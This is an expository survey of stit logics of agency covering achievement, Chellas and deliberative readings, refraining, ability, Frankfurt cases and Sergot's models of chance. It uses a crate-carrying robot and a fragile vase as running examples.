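- It saw to it that if the crate has been delivered, it was dry at ten. The witness is the choice at nine, because with the other setting the robot might have delivered a wet crate.
- It did not see to it that the crate was dry at ten. At nine it could still rain, whatever the robot did with the gate. At ten the crate was already dry.

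The dry crate is due to the weather, which seems right. The inference holds if the order is reversed. In that case, the robot commits itself irrevocably to the delivery at nine o'clock, and at ten it covers the crate, just before the only possible shower. The choice at ten guarantees that the crate stays dry, and the counter is a moment at which the robot has delivered an uncovered crate in the rain.

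### The ten-minute mile

Some achievements do not result from a single choice. In Belnap's example, someone runs a mile at a steady pace and finishes in exactly ten minutes. She had many chances to drop out, perhaps with half the mile to go, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on, with no last chance. It seems obvious that she saw to it that she finished in ten minutes, but no moment meets the positive condition. After each choice she could still have dropped out, so no single choice guaranteed her time.

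Belnap's solution is to let a chain of moments, meaning a set of moments on a single history, act as the witness. We count another moment n′ of the present instant as choice-equivalent to n for the chain if two things hold: n′ comes after at least one member of the chain, and at every member it comes after, the agent's choice leads to both n and n′. The conditions then become:

- Positive condition: Q holds at every moment that is choice-equivalent to n for the chain.
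- Negative condition: for every member of the chain, Q fails at some moment of the present instant that comes after it.

If the runner had dropped out at some point in the chain, her choice there would have been different, so the moments at which she dropped out are not choice-equivalent to the one at which she finished. At every moment that is choice-equivalent to it, she has run the mile in ten minutes. At each moment in the chain, she still might not have finished. She therefore saw to it that she finished in ten minutes, and the chain is the witness. The example assumes that only her own choices could have stopped her. If a dog might have run on to the track and tripped her at any point, she would not have seen to it that she finished in ten minutes, just as the robot did not see to a delivery across the wet ramp.

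Chain witnesses aren't unique. Belnap's *Before refraining* (1991) sets out the theory in detail, and Chellas reports from it that a witnessing chain is still a witness after we cut off its beginning. The runner's choices in the last minute are enough, and so are those in the last second. But all the chains that witness the same sentence at the same moment run up to the same end, in the sense that no point in one comes after the whole of another.

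This looks like a poor account of a ten-minute effort, and the same thing happens when there is a last choice. If the runner's final chance to stop came a hundred metres from the line, that choice would guarantee the result and be its only momentary witness. But at the finish it is also true that she saw to it that she covered the first half in five minutes, and the witness for that lies in the first half. Since seeing to each of two things implies seeing to both together, we can credit her with the whole run, as long as we describe it in stages.

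We need chains only if an agent makes infinitely many choices in a finite time, which *Doing and refraining from refraining* (1994) calls a busy choice sequence. A robot whose controller makes a hundred decisions a second never does this, so single witnesses are enough. The idealisation of infinitely many choices makes more sense for a person whose control over a movement is continuous. Allowing busy choice sequences also affects the logic of refraining.

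Chains do not help with an action that is still under way. At the half-way mark the runner is running a ten-minute mile, even if she then gives up. Every version of stit Müller discusses implies that its complement is true, so none can express this. He proposes a further operator, "is seeing to it that", which we evaluate relative to one of the agent's strategies. A strategy gives a default for each later choice and leaves the other options open, so an agent can be doing something now and fail to finish it.

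### Chellas on the negative condition

Chellas accepts that agency rests on choice but thinks that the negative condition "does not form a proper part of the meaning" of "sees to it that". He remarks that the phrase with that condition would be better read as "sees to it – really".

Chellas's complaint starts from the fact that every logical truth follows from every sentence. If agents saw to all the consequences of what they see to, anyone who saw to anything would also see to it that 0 = 0. The negative condition rules this out, because there is no counter at which 0 is not 0. So we have to give up the negative condition, give up closure under consequence, or accept that nobody ever sees to anything. Belnap gives up closure, but Chellas would rather keep it and says that without it "there is not much to the logic of agency".

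His own theory of 1969, built on the worlds under an agent's control, had the opposite fault. Necessary truths are true at all worlds, so every agent sees to all of them all the time, and the same goes for everything that is already settled by the past. By 1992 Chellas found it hard to believe that agents are accountable for such things. He wanted a position in between:

| | Chellas's 1969 theory | Achievement stit | Chellas in 1992 |
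|---|---|---|---|
| Does seeing to "P and Q" imply seeing to P? | yes | no | yes |
| Do seeing to P and seeing to Q imply seeing to "P and Q"? | yes | yes | yes |
| Do agents see to necessary truths? | always | never | whenever they see to anything |

On the 1992 view, an agent who sees to anything also sees to it that 0 = 0, a "trivial pursuit." This is harmless by itself, since nobody will be blamed for a truth of arithmetic, but settled facts that are not logical truths cause trouble. Chellas points out that the kind of logic he wants already has models, in which some points of evaluation are normal and others are not, but he leaves their philosophical interpretation for another occasion. The obvious interpretation is that a point is normal for an agent when the agent is doing something there. At a normal point, the agent sees to whatever is true at all the point's alternatives, which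 in the 1969 theory share the same past. A robot that is doing anything at all would then see to it that the ramp was wet when it arrived. Chellas wanted to avoid this result, and the interpretation only limits it to agents who are doing something.

Deleting the negative condition from the achievement stit would be worse. Suppose the robot crosses fast and slips. At some moments between the slip and the end of the minute, the robot has only one option, and the crate is broken in every history in that option. Those moments meet the positive condition, so the robot would count as seeing to the breakage. The foreman asleep in his office would too, because his one option contains the same histories.

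Chellas suggests moving the negative part out of the operator and into a separate clause, rather than deleting it, so that the claim of real agency becomes "a sees to it that Q, and it was not settled that Q". The robot then saw to it, in a thin sense, that the ramp was wet, but this doesn't count because it was settled. For deciding which outcomes to attribute to the robot, a suitable pair of clauses gives the same answers as Belnap's single definition. The choice matters when the phrase is part of a larger statement. Suppose a robot has a duty to see to it that its crate is intact at noon, and the crate turns out to be unbreakable. On the achievement reading the robot can't fulfil the duty, because nothing it does makes the difference, whereas on Chellas's reading anything it does fulfils the duty. Chellas's answer seems closer to how we treat duties, and it is a better argument for his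 view than the appeal to how closure under consequence sounds. But to say who broke what, we still need the negative condition, either inside the operator or next to it.

He also objects that the negative condition, together with the independence of agents, implies that no agent ever sees to it that another agent sees to something, which he finds astonishing.

### Seeing to what is already past

The gap between the choice and the present fact led Chellas to an objection that does not depend on the negative condition. Because an achievement sentence refers to an earlier choice, its complement can also be about the past. This is often harmless. If time comes in separate steps, such as days, "John sees to it that yesterday Joan took out the trash" is equivalent to "Yesterday John saw to it that Joan took out the trash", which sounds ordinary.

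The equivalence fails if "once" replaces "yesterday". Suppose that at nine a robot sends a cart on a route past a checkpoint. The cart will pass it at ten or at eleven, depending on the traffic, and would not have passed it at all if the robot had sent it another way. At noon the robot sees to it that the cart has passed the checkpoint. But it did not see to it at ten that the cart was passing, because its choice did not guarantee that the cart would be there at ten. The same is true of eleven. So the robot sees to it that the cart was once passing the checkpoint, although there was no time at which it saw to it that the cart was passing. Chellas gives an abstract model with this structure. The theory lets an agent "see to something that is already so", which he regards as a blemish.

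The cart example makes the result look less strange than he suggests. The two sentences together mean that the robot guaranteed that the cart would pass, but not when. The choice at nine came before the cart passed, so nothing in the model changes the past.

As a remedy, Chellas suggests a "nearly now" requirement, on which the choices that witness a stit sentence must continue right up to the moment at which we evaluate it. This would exclude the cart. It would also exclude anyone who sets a timer at nine for an explosion at noon and can do nothing about it afterwards, and the robot that waited at the foot of the ramp, if it had no further choice during the minute. These are central cases of outcomes due to somebody's choice. If we want the choice and the sentence to belong to the same time, it is better to evaluate the sentence at the moment of choice and put the outcome in the future tense: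 at nine, the person sees to it that there will be an explosion at noon.

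## Acting now, refraining, and being able to do otherwise

Logicians use two readings of "sees to it that" on which the agent chooses now and the outcome comes later, the Chellas stit and the deliberative stit. They differ only over outcomes that were settled whatever the agent chose, which an agent can see to under the Chellas stit but not under the deliberative stit.

### Two readings at the moment of choice

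Both readings evaluate a sentence at a moment m and a history h through it:

- Chellas stit: [a]A is true at m/h just in case A is true at m/h′ for every history h′ in the choice that a makes at m/h.
- Deliberative stit: [a dstit: A] is true at m/h just in case [a]A is true at m/h and A is false at m/h″ for some history h″ through m.

Von Kutschera published the deliberative reading in 1986, and John Horty and Belnap developed it in *The deliberative stit* (1995). In *Combinations of Stit and Actions*, Xu treats the two proposals as independent. Despite its name, the definition does not require deliberation, so a machine that picks its options at random can satisfy it.

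If we write □A for "A is settled", the deliberative stit is the Chellas stit plus "not settled":

[a dstit: A] ↔ [a]A ∧ ¬□A

Conversely, [a]A is equivalent to [a dstit: A] ∨ □A. Xu points out that □A is equivalent to [a]A ∧ ¬[a dstit: A], so we can define each of the three notions from the other two.

If the robot waits, "the crate will be intact in a minute" is true on h5, the only history in its choice, and false on h2, so the robot sees to it on both readings. If the robot crosses fast, its choice is {h1, h2} and the sentence is false on h2, so the robot does not see to it on either reading. Because "the ramp is wet" is settled, the robot sees to it in the Chellas sense whatever it does, but never in the deliberative sense.

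For the crate, the deliberative stit gives the same results at m that the achievement stit gave at the end of the minute. These results also depend on the history. At m it is not settled that the robot sees to it that the crate will be intact, because it is not settled that the robot waits. Once the minute is over, it is settled that the crate is intact, so the robot no longer sees to it in the deliberative sense. We have to put the whole sentence in the past and say that a minute ago the robot saw to it that the crate would be intact.

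This change removes two of the complications in the achievement stit. The definition compares histories at the moment of choice, so it doesn't need instants, although expressing "in a minute" still requires a clock along each history. The past is settled, so nobody can deliberatively see to something wholly in the past, and Chellas's objection about seeing to what is already so doesn't apply.

Gupta's puzzle disappears as well. Suppose a sees to it that P, and also sees to it that if P then Q. Both sentences now concern the same choice, which guarantees Q. Q was not already settled, because if it had been, "if P then Q" would have been settled too. So a sees to it that Q.

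A drawback of this definition is that the runner of the ten-minute mile never deliberatively sees to her time. No single choice guarantees that time, and the definition does not allow for a chain of choices that together guarantee it.

### Why logicians keep the Chellas stit

If A is settled, it is true on every history through m, and so on every history in any choice. In the Chellas sense, then, every agent sees to every necessary truth and every settled fact. For example, the foreman asleep in his office sees to it that two and two make four and that the ramp is wet. By 1992 Chellas himself had come to doubt this consequence.

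Troquard (2007), in *Independent agents in branching time*, explains that we evaluate the Chellas stit at the moment of choice, whereas Chellas's own operator concerns the result at the next moment. Chellas also did not require agents to be independent. Troquard suggests the name "choice stit" and the reading "a chooses such that A". This reading makes the consequence less absurd, because two and two will make four whichever option the robot takes. But even this reading is strained when an agent has only one option, because a sleeping foreman, for example, hardly chooses anything.

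Logicians keep the Chellas stit mostly for technical reasons. It is a normal modal operator, meaning that agents see to all logical truths and to whatever follows from the things they see to, so the standard methods of modal logic apply to it directly. The deliberative stit is not normal, since an agent can see to "P and Q" without seeing to P if P was settled. But we can define the deliberative stit by adding "and it was not settled that A" to the Chellas stit, so we lose nothing by doing the mathematics with the simpler operator. *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (2025) still takes the Chellas stit as basic, and adds operators for the next moment, for "until" and for what each agent ought to do.

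### The axioms

Ming Xu found a complete set of axioms for the Chellas stit without temporal operators, from which we can derive every sentence of the language that is true in all models. Balbiani, Herzig and Troquard (2007), in *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories*, set it out and then simplify it. Three of the principles govern each agent's operator:

- [a](A → B) → ([a]A → [a]B). If a sees to it that B holds if A does, and sees to A, then a sees to B.
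- [a]A → A. Whatever an agent sees to is the case.
- ¬[a]A → [a]¬[a]A. If a does not see to A, then a sees to it that a does not see to A.

The same three principles hold for □, and together with the rules below they make each of these operators an instance of the modal logic S5. Two further axioms connect the operators, with ◇A for "A is true on some history through m":

- □A → [a]A. Every agent sees to whatever is settled.
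- (◇[a]A ∧ ◇[b]B) → ◇([a]A ∧ [b]B), for different agents a and b, and similarly for larger numbers. If a could see to A and b could see to B, there is a history on which both do so.

The rules are that B follows from A and A → B, and that if A is provable then □A is provable.

The last axiom expresses the independence of agents. It implies that □A is equivalent to [a][b]A for any two agents a and b. To see why [a][b]A implies □A, take any history k through m. By independence, a's present choice shares some history with the choice b makes on k. If a's present choice guarantees that b sees to A, then b sees to A on that shared history, so A is true on k as well. Since k was arbitrary, A is settled. Balbiani and colleagues use this equivalence to remove □ from the list of basic operators.

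They also proved that, on either reading, deciding whether a formula without temporal operators is true in some model is NP-complete for one agent and NEXPTIME-complete for several. Roughly, checking a proposed solution is quick with one agent, even if finding it is hard, but can take exponentially long with several.

For the achievement stit, the complete axiomatisation that Balbiani and colleagues report covers only a single agent.

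### Not doing, preventing and refraining

"The robot did not see to it that the crate would be intact" might mean that the robot ensured the opposite, that it simply did not ensure an intact crate, or that it refrained from doing so. A stit sentence has a place for a negation in front of it and another inside it, which lets us distinguish these:

- a sees to it that not-A: [a dstit: ¬A]
- a does not see to A: ¬[a dstit: A]
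- a refrains from seeing to A: [a dstit: ¬[a dstit: A]]

On the deliberative reading, an agent refrains from seeing to A exactly when it does not see to A but could have. Whether a sees to A is the same on every history in one of a's choices, because the first condition depends only on the choice and the second only on the moment. So if a does not see to A, a's choice guarantees that it does not. Refraining also requires that this was not settled, which means that a sees to A on some other history through m.

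The Chellas stit can't express this difference. According to its third axiom, anyone who does not see to A sees to it that they do not see to A, so the sleeping foreman would count as refraining from everything that isn't settled.

The results for the robot, on the deliberative reading, are as follows:

| The crate in a minute | If the robot crosses, at either speed | If the robot waits |
|---|---|---|
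| intact | refrains from seeing to this | sees to this |
| broken | merely does not see to this | sees to it that this is not so |
| delivered and intact | merely does not see to this | sees to it that this is not so |

When the robot crosses, it does not see to it that the crate is intact, because that choice contains a history on which the crate breaks. It could have done so by waiting. It therefore refrains from seeing to it that the crate is intact, both on h1 and h3, where the crate arrives intact, and on h2 and h4, where it breaks. The robot refrains without preventing the crate from arriving intact, since none of its options guarantees that the crate breaks.

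On h2, then, the robot did not see to the breakage, but it did refrain from ruling it out. This is the first criticism of the robot that crossed that we can draw from the theory. It is weak by itself, because it applies equally to the slow crossing and to crossings that went well. A robot could avoid it only by never attempting a delivery on a wet ramp.

On the deliberative reading, the waiting robot does not refrain from breaking the crate, because it could not have guaranteed a broken crate. If it also had the option of driving off the side of the ramp, it could have guaranteed one, and waiting would count as refraining. In ordinary English we might well say that the robot refrains even without that option, because we use "break" for outcomes that someone only risked.

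The definition of refraining is broader than the everyday word. People usually say that someone refrained from something only if they had considered doing it. Under this definition, the robot refrains from guaranteeing an intact crate even if its planner never compared waiting with crossing. And if the foreman is awake and could lock the gate, lift a chair or ring his sister, he refrains from seeing to each of these things that he doesn't do. We normally mention an omission only when there was some reason to expect the act, and the tree doesn't represent such reasons. If the foreman had agreed to lock the gate, his agreement would make this omission worth asking about.

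The time of evaluation matters for omissions too. While asleep, a foreman has only one option, so he doesn't refrain from locking the gate. But suppose he chose to take a sleeping pill an hour earlier, that the pill was certain to work, and that he would otherwise have been able to lock the gate at the right time. Then we find the omission by evaluating at that earlier moment, when he still had a choice and saw to it that he would not lock the gate.

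### Refraining from refraining

On the deliberative reading, a robot does something if and only if it refrains from refraining from doing it. The proof uses the result that refraining from something amounts to not doing it when one could have.

1. Suppose that a refrains from refraining from A. Then a does not refrain from A but could have.
2. Since a could have refrained from A, there is some history through m on which a sees to A.
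3. If a did not see to A on the actual history, then a would be refraining from A, contrary to step 1. So a sees to A.

For the reverse, suppose that a sees to A. Then a is not refraining from A. Since A was not settled, it fails on some other history through m. On that history, a does not see to A but could have. So a could have refrained from A but does not, which means that a refrains from refraining from A.

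The achievement stit makes matters harder because the choices involved may lie at different moments. Belnap shows that refraining from refraining still implies doing, provided that no agent makes infinitely many real choices in a bounded interval of time. He dismisses supposed counterexamples about people who lock themselves in rooms or get drunk, and an example shows why they fail. Suppose that at nine the foreman locks himself out of the control room, so that at ten he can't ring the alarm. He has still refrained from ringing it, and he did so at nine, because locking himself out guaranteed that he would not ring the alarm when he otherwise might have.

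If we allow infinitely many choices in a bounded interval, refraining from refraining from seeing to Q no longer implies seeing to Q. Belnap gives a model in which an agent does the first but not the second, though he admits that he doesn't understand it in intuitive terms.

### What an agent is able to do

An agent is able to see to A if it sees to A on some history through the present moment. For the deliberative stit, this is written ◇[a dstit: A]. Troquard reads ability with the Chellas stit in the corresponding way, as "there is a history where a chooses such that" A holds. The two abilities differ only over settled facts, which every agent is able to see to in the Chellas sense and no agent is able to see to in the deliberative sense.

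At the foot of the ramp, the robot can see to it that the crate will be intact, because it can wait. It can't see to it that the crate is delivered, even though delivery is possible. Abilities also don't always combine. The robot can see to it that the crate leaves the foot of the ramp, and it can see to it that the crate will be intact, but it can't see to both together.

In the stit sense, an agent is able to do something on a particular occasion only if it can guarantee the result. This sense suits the question of whether a robot could have made sure that a crate was delivered, but it is too strict for judging the robot's general competence, which can include occasional failures. An engineer whose robot delivers nineteen crates out of twenty can reasonably say that it is able to deliver crates.

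Many philosophers who think that free will is compatible with determinism understand ability differently. Sekatskaya and Schurz (2021) describe these accounts as conditional: an agent could have done otherwise if it had an ability that, under certain conditions, would have led to the other act had the agent tried to use it. An agent can have such an ability even if the past had already settled that it would not try. On the stit account, the alternative must lie on a history that is still open. If only one history runs through m, nobody can see to anything in the deliberative sense, and in the Chellas sense everybody sees to everything that is true. Someone who holds a conditional account can still use the formulas, but needs a tree whose branches represent what would happen if the agent tried various things, rather than what is objectively still possible.

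### Could have done otherwise

Suppose an agent a saw to it that A, and we ask whether a could have done otherwise. Belnap observes that without stit it is unclear where to put the negation in "otherwise". The question might be whether A could have failed to happen, which is not about what a could do. It might also be whether a could have seen to it that not-A, or whether a could have refrained from seeing to it that A.

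On the deliberative reading, an agent who sees to A could always have refrained. Since A was not settled, there is some history through m on which A fails. On that history, the agent could have seen to A but does not, so it refrains. But the agent may have been unable to guarantee that A would fail. For example, the robot that waits sees to it that the crate will be intact, but it had no option that would have guaranteed a broken crate.

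The achievement reading implies neither ability. We can adapt Belnap's counterexample to a ramp with a lay-by half-way up. At the foot, the robot can wait or set off at a fixed speed. When it reaches the lay-by, the gate is open or shut by chance. If the gate is open, the robot can pull in, which guarantees that the crate will be intact, or drive on, in which case its wheels may hold or slip. If the gate is shut, the robot has no further choice, and its wheels may hold or slip.

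The robot waits, and at the end of the minute it has seen to it that the crate is intact. It could not have seen to it that the crate was broken, since no option guaranteed that. Could it have ensured that it would refrain from seeing to the intact crate? Its only alternative was to set off, which might have led to any of the following:

- The gate is open and the robot pulls in. It then sees to the crate's being intact after all.
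- The gate is open and the robot drives on. It then refrains, because it chose not to guarantee an intact crate when it could have.
- The gate is shut. The robot then does not see to the crate's being intact, but it does not refrain either. When it set off, it might still have found the gate open and pulled in, so no choice of its own guaranteed that it would not see to the intact crate.

So refraining was possible, but no choice at the foot of the ramp would have guaranteed it. The robot had a strategy for not seeing to the intact crate, which was to set off and, if it found the gate open, drive past. If it knew of this strategy and stuck to it, it was certain not to see to the intact crate. Belnap thinks this is far from what most experts on free will mean by "could have done otherwise".

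The deliberative reading gives a different answer for the same ramp because it considers only the choice at the foot. Waiting there guarantees an intact crate and setting off does not, so a robot that sets off refrains from seeing to it that the crate is intact. What it does at the lay-by is a separate choice with its own alternatives. This seems the better way to describe the case. If we want to know what the robot could have done at the foot of the ramp, a second opportunity half-way up should not stop us from saying that it refrained at the first.

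### Frankfurt's cases

In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued against the principle that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. In his examples, someone acts for their own reasons, but a standby mechanism would have made them do the same thing if they hadn't. Suppose Ann can push a crate off a ledge or leave it there. If she chooses to leave it, a hidden device will take control of her arm and make her push it. She pushes the crate off on her own initiative, and it breaks. She seems responsible, even though the crate would have broken whatever she chose.

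"The crate will be broken" is settled at the moment of Ann's choice, so she does not see to it in the deliberative sense. She does not see to it in the achievement sense either, because there is no counter. She does see to it in the Chellas sense, but so does everyone else. "Ann will push the crate without the device," however, is not settled. She sees to that, and she could have refrained by leaving the crate alone. A defender of the principle can say that this is what she is responsible for. Frankfurt's supporters will reply that we blame her for the broken crate, and that the chance to have the device move her arm instead is too slight an alternative to explain the blame.

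The example changes if the device reacts to some sign before she chooses, such as a blush. To draw the tree, we have to specify whether the absence of a blush settles what she will do. If it leaves open whether she will push, she still has an alternative when she chooses. If it guarantees that she will push, she has only one option at that moment and sees to nothing in the deliberative sense. But this second version assumes that someone can be responsible for a decision settled before she made it, which many defenders of the principle deny.

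If "done otherwise" means securing the opposite, and responsibility requires no more than deliberative agency, the logic shows that the principle is too strong, because an agent can see to an outcome without being able to secure its opposite. But the logic can't show that responsibility requires the ability to refrain. Seeing to something implies that ability only because the deliberative stit has a negative condition, so using the result against Frankfurt would be circular. He could accept every theorem about the deliberative stit and still deny that Ann must have seen to the breakage, in that sense, to be responsible for it.

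## When the environment settles part of the outcome

On every reading so far, an agent sees to an outcome only if its choices guarantee it. Few choices of practical importance do that. A surgeon may operate well and still lose the patient, while a careless driver usually gets home without hitting anyone. This suggests an argument against using stit to decide which outcomes belong to an agent:

1. An agent sees to an outcome only if the agent's choices guaranteed it.
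2. Most choices leave the result partly to events that no agent controls.
3. So agents do not see to most of the results for which we praise and blame them.

In the crate example, the robot loses credit along with blame. A robot that crosses fast sees to neither the breakage nor the delivery, so anyone who excuses it for the breakage on this ground must also deny it credit for the delivery. A robot that carries crates across wet ramps all year has seen to none of its deliveries. If its owner rewarded it for the intact crates it saw to and penalised it for the broken ones, it would do best to stay at the foot of the ramp.

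A determinist will reject premise 2. On this view, a fast crossing that breaks the crate was certain to break it, so the robot does see to the breakage, and anyone who accepts the argument mistakes our ignorance of the outcome for indeterminacy in the world. But even if the determinist is right, the stit verdict depends on whether the outcome was a matter of chance, and ordinary speakers ignore this. They say that someone broke a vase without first finding out whether its fall was a matter of chance, and they would not take the statement back if it turned out to be.

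We can replace the guarantee with a weaker relation, or we can look for something the agent did guarantee that is close to the outcome, such as a risk or the result of a series of choices.

### Rain and a fragile vase

The computer scientist Marek Sergot examined the difficulty through small examples in a chapter of *Nuel Belnap on Indeterminism and Free Action* (2014), edited by Müller. His models are transition systems, which contain states, such as "the vase is indoors and it is not raining", and transitions from one state to a resulting state. For each agent, the model also groups the transitions from a given state by that agent's action. These groups serve as Belnap's choices, so a transition is much like a history that lasts for one step.

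The main formulas describe transitions:

- 0:F means that F holds in the state where the transition starts, and 1:F that F holds in the state where it ends.
- [a]φ and □φ are the Chellas stit and "settled", applied to transitions from the same state instead of histories through a moment.
- E<sub>a</sub>φ means [a]φ ∧ ¬□φ. Sergot reads it as "a brings it about, perhaps unwittingly, that φ".

E<sub>a</sub> has the same form as the deliberative stit, so its verdicts carry over.

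In one example, an agent can move a precious vase between indoors and outdoors, and it may or may not be raining afterwards. Suppose the agent carries the vase out and it rains. The agent brought it about that the vase was outside (E<sub>a</sub> 1:out is true), because carrying it out guarantees that it ends up outside and leaving it where it was does not. But the agent did not bring it about that the vase was outside in the rain (E<sub>a</sub> 1:(out ∧ rain) is false), because it might not have rained.

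Sergot then gives the agent a duty that the vase should not be outside in the rain. If the vase is outside and it is not yet raining, there are four possible transitions:

| What the agent does | Weather afterwards | Does the agent comply? | Did its action guarantee this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| leaves the vase outside | dry | yes | no |
| leaves the vase outside | rain | no | no |
| brings the vase in | dry | yes | yes |
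| brings the vase in | rain | yes | yes |

An agent that leaves the vase out on a dry day complies by luck. Sergot writes green(a) for "a complies" and rules out such luck with the formula green(a) → [a]green(a), which means that whenever the agent complies, its action guarantees that it does. He offers this as an optional test for regulations and for specifications of computer systems. Two weaker requirements are that compliance be possible and that the agent have some action that guarantees it. The duty about the vase meets both but fails Sergot's test. A duty to deliver the crate intact across the wet ramp meets only the first, since intact delivery is possible but the robot can't guarantee it.

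We can remove the luck by requiring the agent to bring the vase in whenever it is outside, so that compliance depends only on what the agent does. Under this duty, an agent that leaves the vase out does wrong even if the day stays dry. This seems right if we want to criticise careless conduct that happens to turn out well. In *A stit Logic Analysis of Morally Lucky and Legally Lucky Action Outcomes* (2014), Jan Broersen considers the most interesting kind of moral luck to be cases like this, where nature or other agents keep bad conduct from having a bad result.

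In another of Sergot's examples, the vase is on a table. The agent can lift its end of the table or leave it alone. If it lifts, the vase may stay on or fall, and if the vase falls it may or may not break. If the agent leaves the table alone, the vase stays where it is. Suppose the agent lifts the table and the vase falls and breaks. According to the formulas, the agent brings it about that the table tilts, but not that the vase falls or breaks. The vase might have stayed on, so E<sub>a</sub> falls and E<sub>a</sub> 1:broken are both false.

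Sergot thinks this leaves out something important. The vase would not have fallen if the agent had left the table alone, and we would say without hesitation that the agent broke it. He thinks nearly everything we want to say about agency in practice requires a relation weaker than E<sub>a</sub>. He also denies that this relation requires the outcome to be highly probable, since a gunshot that was very unlikely to be fatal still counts as a killing when someone dies of it. In his chapter he tries two weaker relations and rejects both. He returned to the problem in *Actual Cause and Chancy Causation in Stit* (Sergot 2022).

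Whether the example counts against the definition depends on how we read the operator. In seminar slides with the same title, Sergot (2021) gives "causes/is responsible for" as a common informal reading of stit. On that reading, the verdict about the vase is wrong. If we read the operator as "a's choice guarantees that", the verdict is correct, because lifting the table did not guarantee that the vase would break. The definition therefore works as an account of what choices guarantee, but we can't use it by itself to decide who caused an outcome.

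### When chance acts

Even if the robot did not see to it that the crate broke, it may have seen to it that the crate was at risk. We say the crate is at risk at a moment if it is still possible then that it will break during the minute.

In the original example, the wheels either hold or slip part-way across. So at moment r, one second after a fast start, h1 and h2 are both still open and the crate is at risk. Crossing fast guarantees that the crate will be at risk a second later, while waiting guarantees that it won't be. The robot that crosses fast therefore sees to it, in the deliberative sense, that the crate will be at risk, whether or not the crate then breaks.

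Now suppose that the wheels hold or slip at the instant the robot sets off, so that h1 and h2 divide at m. A second later there is no risk in the ordinary sense, because the crate is certain to break on h2 and can no longer break on h1. Crossing fast therefore does not guarantee that breakage will still be possible a second later, and the robot does not see to that. Breakage is possible at m itself, but it is possible whatever the robot chooses, so the robot does not see to that either. In this version nobody sees to the risk by a choice at m.

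The two versions may differ by a fraction of a second. It would be strange if the robot's having exposed the crate to danger depended on whether the wheels slipped at once or slightly later. The trouble comes from treating the risk as a condition that the crate is in after the choice. We can instead compare the robot's options at m, with B for "the crate will be broken a minute from now":

¬[a]¬B ∧ ◇[a]¬B

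This formula means that the crate could still break given the robot's choice, and that another choice would have ruled out breakage. In both versions, the formula is true if the robot crosses and false if the robot waits. It amounts to saying that the robot refrains from seeing to it that the crate does not break.

The agent still refrains when the timing changes. In general, whether an agent sees to a final outcome by its choice at m, in the Chellas or the deliberative sense, depends only on which histories each option contains and in which of those histories the outcome occurs. Moving a chance event from one second after m to ten seconds after m changes neither of these. It changes only what is still possible at the moments in between.

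We can hold the robot answerable for the risk it took, but we still have to consider separately whether it broke anything. Two robots may cross equally fast, and only the one that broke a crate has that breakage to answer for.

### How much detail a model needs

A model's level of detail can change the verdict even when timing is not an issue. In an example of Sergot's, agents a and b are in a room with a doorway too narrow for both to pass through at once. In a simple model, a goes through, b goes through, or both stay. If a goes through, each of them brings it about that b stays in the room.

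A finer model represents whether each agent tries to go through. If both try, either both fail or a, who is stronger, gets through. Suppose that both try and a succeeds. Agent a still brings it about that b stays in the room, because b never gets through when a tries. In the simple model b also brought this about, but in the finer one b does not, because b tried to leave and would have got through if a had not tried.

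Sergot sees no general reason to prefer the most detailed model, and he doubts that a most detailed model exists, since any transition may turn out to have parts when we look more closely. This worries him because the formulas whose truth value changes with the level of detail are the ones the models are supposed to help us evaluate.

Adding detail doesn't always change the verdict. If we divide the robot's crossing into a hundred moments at which it has no real choice, the verdict at m about the delivery stays the same. But suppose "cross fast" covers several angles at which the robot could meet the ramp, the wheels are certain to hold at one of them, and the controller can select that angle. If we list the angles as separate options, a robot that selects the safe one sees to the delivery. A model with the single option "cross fast" would not show this. Sergot makes a related point about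 moving the vase. If "moving" stands for a long process of packing and carrying, the agent may act differently once rain starts, so we may no longer want to count the wet and dry transitions as the same action.

So when we ask about a final outcome, we can leave out detail that doesn't affect anyone's options. The doorway example fits this rule because the finer model changes the agent's options from "go through or stay" to "try or don't try". We can't use the rule to find out which options an agent really has. For a robot, we have to inspect its controller.

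### Nature as an agent

We could also treat Nature as an agent and attribute to it the outcomes that no other agent chose. Belnap objects to counting Nature as an agent, but in many computer science models every event results from agents' choices. *Concurrent Game Structures for Temporal STIT Logic* (Boudou and Lorini, 2018) starts from a standard kind of model in which every agent picks an action in each state and the combination of actions determines the next state. If the robot is the only agent in such a model, a fast crossing from a given state can have only one result.

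We can model a slip in two ways. One is to drop the requirement that the combined actions determine the next state, as Boudou and Lorini do. They prove that a formula of their language is satisfiable in the resulting structures exactly when it is satisfiable in Belnap's trees with discrete time. The other is to keep the requirement and add Nature as another player, whose move determines whether the wheels hold.

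Adding Nature as an agent does not change what the robot sees to, as long as the robot's options still leave the same outcomes open, but it does add outcomes that Nature sees to. Suppose that Nature moves at r, after a fast start, and has the options {h1} and {h2}. Nature then sees to it that the crate arrives whole on h1 and that it breaks on h2. The credit for the safe arrival and the blame for the breakage, which were not assigned to the robot, are now assigned to Nature, which here stands for the ramp.

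If Nature moves at the same time as the robot, we have to decide whether the independence of agents applies to it. Independence requires each of Nature's options to share a history with each of the robot's, including waiting. But waiting contains only h5, which can't belong to two of Nature's options at once. In the original tree, then, Nature has only one option at m. To give it more, we must divide h5 into several histories on which the robot waits. One way to match the chances in the example is to give Nature three options, with chances of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05:

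| The robot | Ramp safe at either speed | Ramp safe only at low speed | Ramp safe at neither speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| crosses fast | delivered intact | broken | broken |
| crosses slowly | delivered intact | delivered intact | broken |
| waits | intact, not delivered | intact, not delivered | intact, not delivered |

When the crate breaks in this model, neither the robot nor Nature sees to the breakage on its own. The robot's option also contains a history in which the ramp is safe, and Nature's option contains one in which the robot waits. Only their choices together guarantee that the crate breaks.

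The bottom row adds something to the original tree. When the robot waits, there is now a fact about whether a crossing would have broken the crate. This helps if we want to say that the robot avoided an accident by waiting. But it means that the ramp's response to a crossing was definite even though none took place, and someone who thinks the slip was truly a matter of chance may not accept that.

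Treating Nature as a player is useful because a guarantee then becomes a move that works whatever the other players do, and we can look for such moves with game theory. Treating Nature this way does no harm in calculations about the robot, provided that we check the added histories. But Belnap's objection still applies when we want to know who is answerable, because a ramp can't give an account of what happened.

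We can also do the opposite and treat an agent as part of the environment. Sergot describes two cyclists, a and b, who approach each other on a path. They avoid a crash if both swerve left or both swerve right, and b always swerves left by reflex. If the model contains only what b will actually do, b has one option, and a alone brings about the crash by swerving right. If the model also includes the possibility that b departs from its usual procedure and swerves right, neither cyclist alone brings about the same crash. Sergot finds this "slightly disturbing" and knows of no general principle for choosing between the models.

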